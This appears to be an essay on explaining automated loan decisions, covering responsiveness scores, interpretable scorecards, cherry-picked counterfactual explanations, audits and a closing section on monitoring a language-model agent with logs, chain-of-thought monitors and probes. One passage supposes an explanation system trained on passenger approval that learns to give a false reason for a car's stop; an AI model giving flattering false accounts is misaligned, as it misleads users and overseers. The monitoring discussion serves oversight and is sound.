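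Naming the task can greatly change the verdict on a method, as a loan example shows. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that American lenders typically choose the reasons in a rejection letter by taking the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They asked whether changing those features would get the applicant a loan. They give each feature a *responsiveness score*, the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because finding one would always get her approved. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

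They then trained a logistic regression on a FICO credit dataset and used SHAP and LIME to list up to four features for each rejected applicant. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, no feature could have reversed the decision by itself. Neither method could have avoided much of this, because only 41.0% of rejected applicants could have gained approval by changing a single feature. For those applicants, the SHAP list included such a feature a little over half the time, and the LIME list less than one time in five. Another 22.2% of rejected applicants could not have gained approval whatever they changed, so any list of features would have given them false hope.

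Starting from the task works less well when people disagree about what the task is. A bank could decide that its letters exist to reduce complaints, and rigorously measure whether they do. An applicant may also have several tasks that conflict. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a letter about the features she can most easily change might hide that the decision depended largely on her race. That letter would help her reapply but discourage her from suing.

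### Insist on an interpretable model

Rudin argues that organisations should not deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This rule avoids many of these problems because the applicant, the engineer and the regulator can all read the same model, without relying on a separate explanation that might misdescribe it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a black box always leaves its owner some discretion over the explanation, so a society that wants to allow no such discretion has to require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

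The rule doesn't help where no readable model can do the job, as with general-purpose language models. A readable model can also be a bad one. Cheon and colleagues invent a dataset that records only whether each person is at least 60 years old and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. The most accurate model for this data approves only people under 60 with that much saved. The model is easy to understand, but people aged 60 or older can do nothing to get approved. A regulator would spot this problem in seconds, which is an advantage over a black box, but someone still has to forbid the model.

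Rudin's rule is a good default for choosing a model, but a simple model doesn't settle what to tell people. An American bank with a readable scorecard can still choose which reason for a rejection to put first.

### Give each audience its own explanation

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that there is no agreement about what "explainable" means because several communities are involved, whose concerns are broadly compatible but not identical. A pluralist concludes that each community should get its own explanation. Gomes and colleagues apply this to a model that finds cancer in X-rays. An engineer sees heat maps from each layer of the network, an oncologist reads that certain cells look denser than the tissue around them, and a patient sees that the model's labels match those of human experts. The patient gets evidence that the model is reliable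 rather than an account of how it works, and that evidence may well be what she needs.

Gomes and colleagues also want the patient's explanation to win her trust, but they warn that this aim can lead to false explanations. Suppose a separate system explains why a self-driving car stopped, and its training rewards explanations that passengers like. It may learn to give a red light as the reason when the car really stopped because of rain.

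Pluralists therefore need a way to check that the different accounts fit together. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people moved between roles and wanted both global and local explanations, preferably with links between them. The bank could use such links as a test by applying the general description it gave the regulator to one applicant's record and checking whether it yields the decision and the reasons in her letter. If, according to the description, higher income never hurts, no letter should imply the opposite, but such conflicts can happen. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, Cheon and colleagues found that a change in income would lead one model to approve the application only if income fell by at least 581.

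Accounts can pass the test and still be false, since all of them could come from the same faulty summary. Tailoring also creates a new way to discriminate. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that sends one group small, practical suggestions and tells another to make large changes to their income. Every letter is correct and the model treats both groups alike, so only someone who compared the letters across groups would notice the discrimination.

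### Let people contest the decision

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) separates *outward* transparency from *functional* transparency. Outward transparency means honesty about what a system is for, what it can do and whether the user is dealing with a machine. Functional transparency concerns how the system works, either in general or in a particular decision. Walmsley thinks functional transparency may be unattainable for many learned systems, and for those he tentatively proposes contestability, because a person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. A human reviewer could overrule the system, developers could collect users' judgements of its fairness while building it, and they could treat successful challenges as errors in later training.

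This works very well when a clerk has entered an applicant's monthly income as her yearly income. She needs to see the data and reach someone who can correct them, but she doesn't need to know how the model works. This approach works badly for discrimination because, as Walmsley himself notes, it shows up as a general pattern in statistics, whereas an organisation can usually find some plausible defence of a single decision. An applicant who has only her own decision letter can't see that pattern, so she needs someone else to hold the statistics.

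Learning from challenges to a system's decisions is difficult. Walmsley's model is a music service that adapts when listeners dislike a song, but he accepts that a court and a defendant, unlike the service and its listener, want different things. For loans, he suggests learning from people who repaid despite a prediction that they would not. But the bank sees such cases only if it lends to people whom the model would reject. The people who appeal may also differ from those who give up, so training on appeals could favour the persistent. Walmsley argues for contestability but gives no data on how appeals turn out, and he admits that human reviewers can be slow or biased. His proposal seems best as an addition to the other three, because a right to object is much more useful to someone who knows which data the bank used.

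### Picking the explanation that flatters

Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from *adversarial* ones. An engineer debugging her own bank's model benefits from seeing many explanations, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination gets whichever one the bank selects. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Goethals and colleagues list several motives for choosing one explanation over another: hiding unfairness or shifting blame, promoting a political belief, and making money, for instance by advising a job applicant to learn Python and showing an advertisement for a Python course beside the advice.

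Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define the offence precisely. The provider has a set of possible explanations and a rule for ranking them, and an explanation is *cherry-picked* if it isn't the one that the rule puts first. In their example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. It would approve her with any of these sets of changes:

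| New values | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income 28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| Income 26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.03 |
| Income 35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| Income 30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Income 30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

A bank that ranks explanations by the fewest changes must send the one in the top row, which reveals that gender matters. To avoid revealing this, it can send the second row and announce afterwards that it ranks by distance (with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Both rules are defensible, so an auditor who checks the letter against the announced rule will find nothing wrong.

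An audit can miss even a false statement about the rule. In a test on census data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first ten cases revealed the deception, but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss it 43% of the time, and an auditor would need about 36 cases to reduce that to 5%. These figures assume that she can rerun the whole procedure. If she doesn't know the random seeds, she may be unable to tell deliberate selection from ordinary variation. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so a high quality score is not evidence that the provider is honest.

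When an auditor can run the bank's model, Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself. This is clearly right for detecting discrimination, because she can change only the gender in thousands of records and count how many decisions change. But an applicant can't run this test, and still needs advice that the bank hasn't distorted in its own interest.

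### Who should decide?

Goethals and colleagues argue that when interests conflict, the provider should not choose the explanation alone. They want governments to set standards after consulting the people affected, and independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their methods and settings. Hinns and colleagues call for shared standards within an industry such as banking. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a *fiduciary duty*, a legal obligation to act in another person's interest, like the one a lawyer owes a client.

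However, a fiduciary bank would need facts that its model doesn't contain to give good advice. Moving to a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets her length of employment, which might lose her the loan. She might also be ill or caring for a parent. To choose the best advice for her, the bank would have to learn far more about her life than it needs to decide on the loan. Barocas and colleagues discuss letting her explore the options herself with an interactive tool instead, but that could reveal enough to copy the model.

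Conflicts of interest are a sensible basis for deciding who should choose each form of transparency. The bank can choose its engineers' tools, because it suffers if they work badly. A regulator should set the ranking rule for letters to applicants, and a court or supervisory authority should settle disputes over secrecy, as EU law already provides. If there are several honest routes to a loan, the applicant should choose among them.

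### The loan case, worked through

The bank should first compare readable models with its best black box on its own data. Suppose the four-item scorecard does about as well. The rejected applicant has only a steady job, which leaves her 3 points short of approval. She can make up the difference with a clean payment record (3 points), or with both savings (2) and a home (1). Every other combination that works includes one of these two options.

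The letter can therefore list every minimal route to approval, so that the bank doesn't select only the routes that suit it. A bank that sells mortgages, for example, might otherwise mention only the savings and the home. Since the applicant can't undo a missed payment, the bank should also tell her how long missed payments count against her.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If a rejected loan applicant made the change it describes, the bank would have to give her the loan, even if it had since replaced its model. A bank can't sensibly promise this for ever, because the economy changes, but a promise with an expiry date would let her plan.

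| Person | What the bank should provide | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The data used, the main reasons, both routes to approval, and a reviewer who can correct mistakes | Whether the bank treats similar people alike |
| Engineer | The scorecard, a record of each run, and tests on altered cases | Whether the results are lawful, and which changes applicants can manage |
| Regulator | The scorecard, the power to run it on her own cases, and results for each group | What an individual should do next, and errors in a single person's data |

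Only a few of the conflicts between these needs are logically unavoidable. If retraining swaps two correlated features in the ranking, the applicant's letter should use the ranking from the version that rejected her, while a summary for the regulator meant to outlast retraining should report them as tied. The conflicts over robust recourse and over what an attribution reveals don't arise for a linear scorecard. With a black box, the bank could list the applicant's options with their distances, and rerun the model to check what a change would do.

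The main reason for refusing the applicant depends on whom the bank compares her with, so the conflict over it is one of definition. The bank should choose one comparison in advance. Comparing her with people who barely passed seems better here, because it ranks missed payments above savings, and savings alone would not get her the loan.

The bank can accept more or less of each remaining drawback. A full letter takes longer to read. Publishing the scorecard helps competitors and applicants who borrow money for a day to inflate their savings. Audits take staff time, and the readable model may be somewhat less accurate. If the black box turns out to be much more accurate, the bank may reasonably keep it. The bank could then no longer list every route to approval, and the applicant would depend much more on the ranking rule and on outside testing.

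### What to write down

For any of this to be checkable later, the bank has to record its choices before it sees the applications they will affect. The record should contain:

- the readable models it tried, how accurate they were, and why it chose the model it did;
- the exact version of the model, with a public commitment that prevents a later swap;
- the explanation method, with its settings, random seeds, comparison group, ranking rule and way of breaking ties;
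- for each applicant, the data, the score, every explanation the bank generated and the one it sent;
- the results of tests with real readers, and the number and outcome of appeals.

Hinns and colleagues add that a provider should limit its search for explanations by the number of steps rather than by time, because a faster computer finds more in the same time. They also warn that an auditor who reproduces an explanation has shown only that the stated procedure could have produced it. A bank could try twenty ranking rules on last year's applicants and commit to the most flattering one. Recording the rule in advance prevents the bank from changing it for a particular applicant, but only an outside standard prevents the bank from choosing a rule because its results are flattering.

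### When the system is a language-model agent

Now suppose the bank uses an *agent*, a language model that works through an application in many steps. It reads the applicant's letter, searches databases, keeps notes and drafts a decision. No short list of rules describes what it does. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that methods designed for single predictions work poorly for such systems. They list what may need to be transparent, including the agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools, and propose a standard record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, to serve several purposes at once. In their survey, they find large gaps in methods for interpreting tool use, memory and groups of agents.

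The bank has to combine partial methods, starting with the most dependable. A log of every search and its result would show that the agent had opened another customer's file, even if its written reasoning never mentioned this. The log doesn't show why the agent gave one fact more weight than another. To find out whether the applicant's cancer treatment affected the decision, the bank can run the agent on her letter with and without the mention of it, repeating each version many times because the output varies. If the agent rejects her in 60 of 100 runs with the treatment mentioned and 40 of 100 without it, the difference is nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

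Such tests cover only the influences that someone thought to check. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may catch others, and a probe on the activations can check for a few known concepts, but either can miss what it is meant to detect. These methods may also fail on the same cases, so the bank shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if they were independent. It should plant known problems in test applications and count how many the methods catch together. The applicant still needs a human reviewer with access to the log and the authority to reverse the decision.

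The bank can also give the agent less to decide. The agent could extract the four facts the scorecard needs and cite the document each came from, and the bank could then use the scorecard to make the decision. A loan officer can check four facts in a few minutes. But anything else in the letter, such as a good reason for the missed payments, would count only if a person read it.
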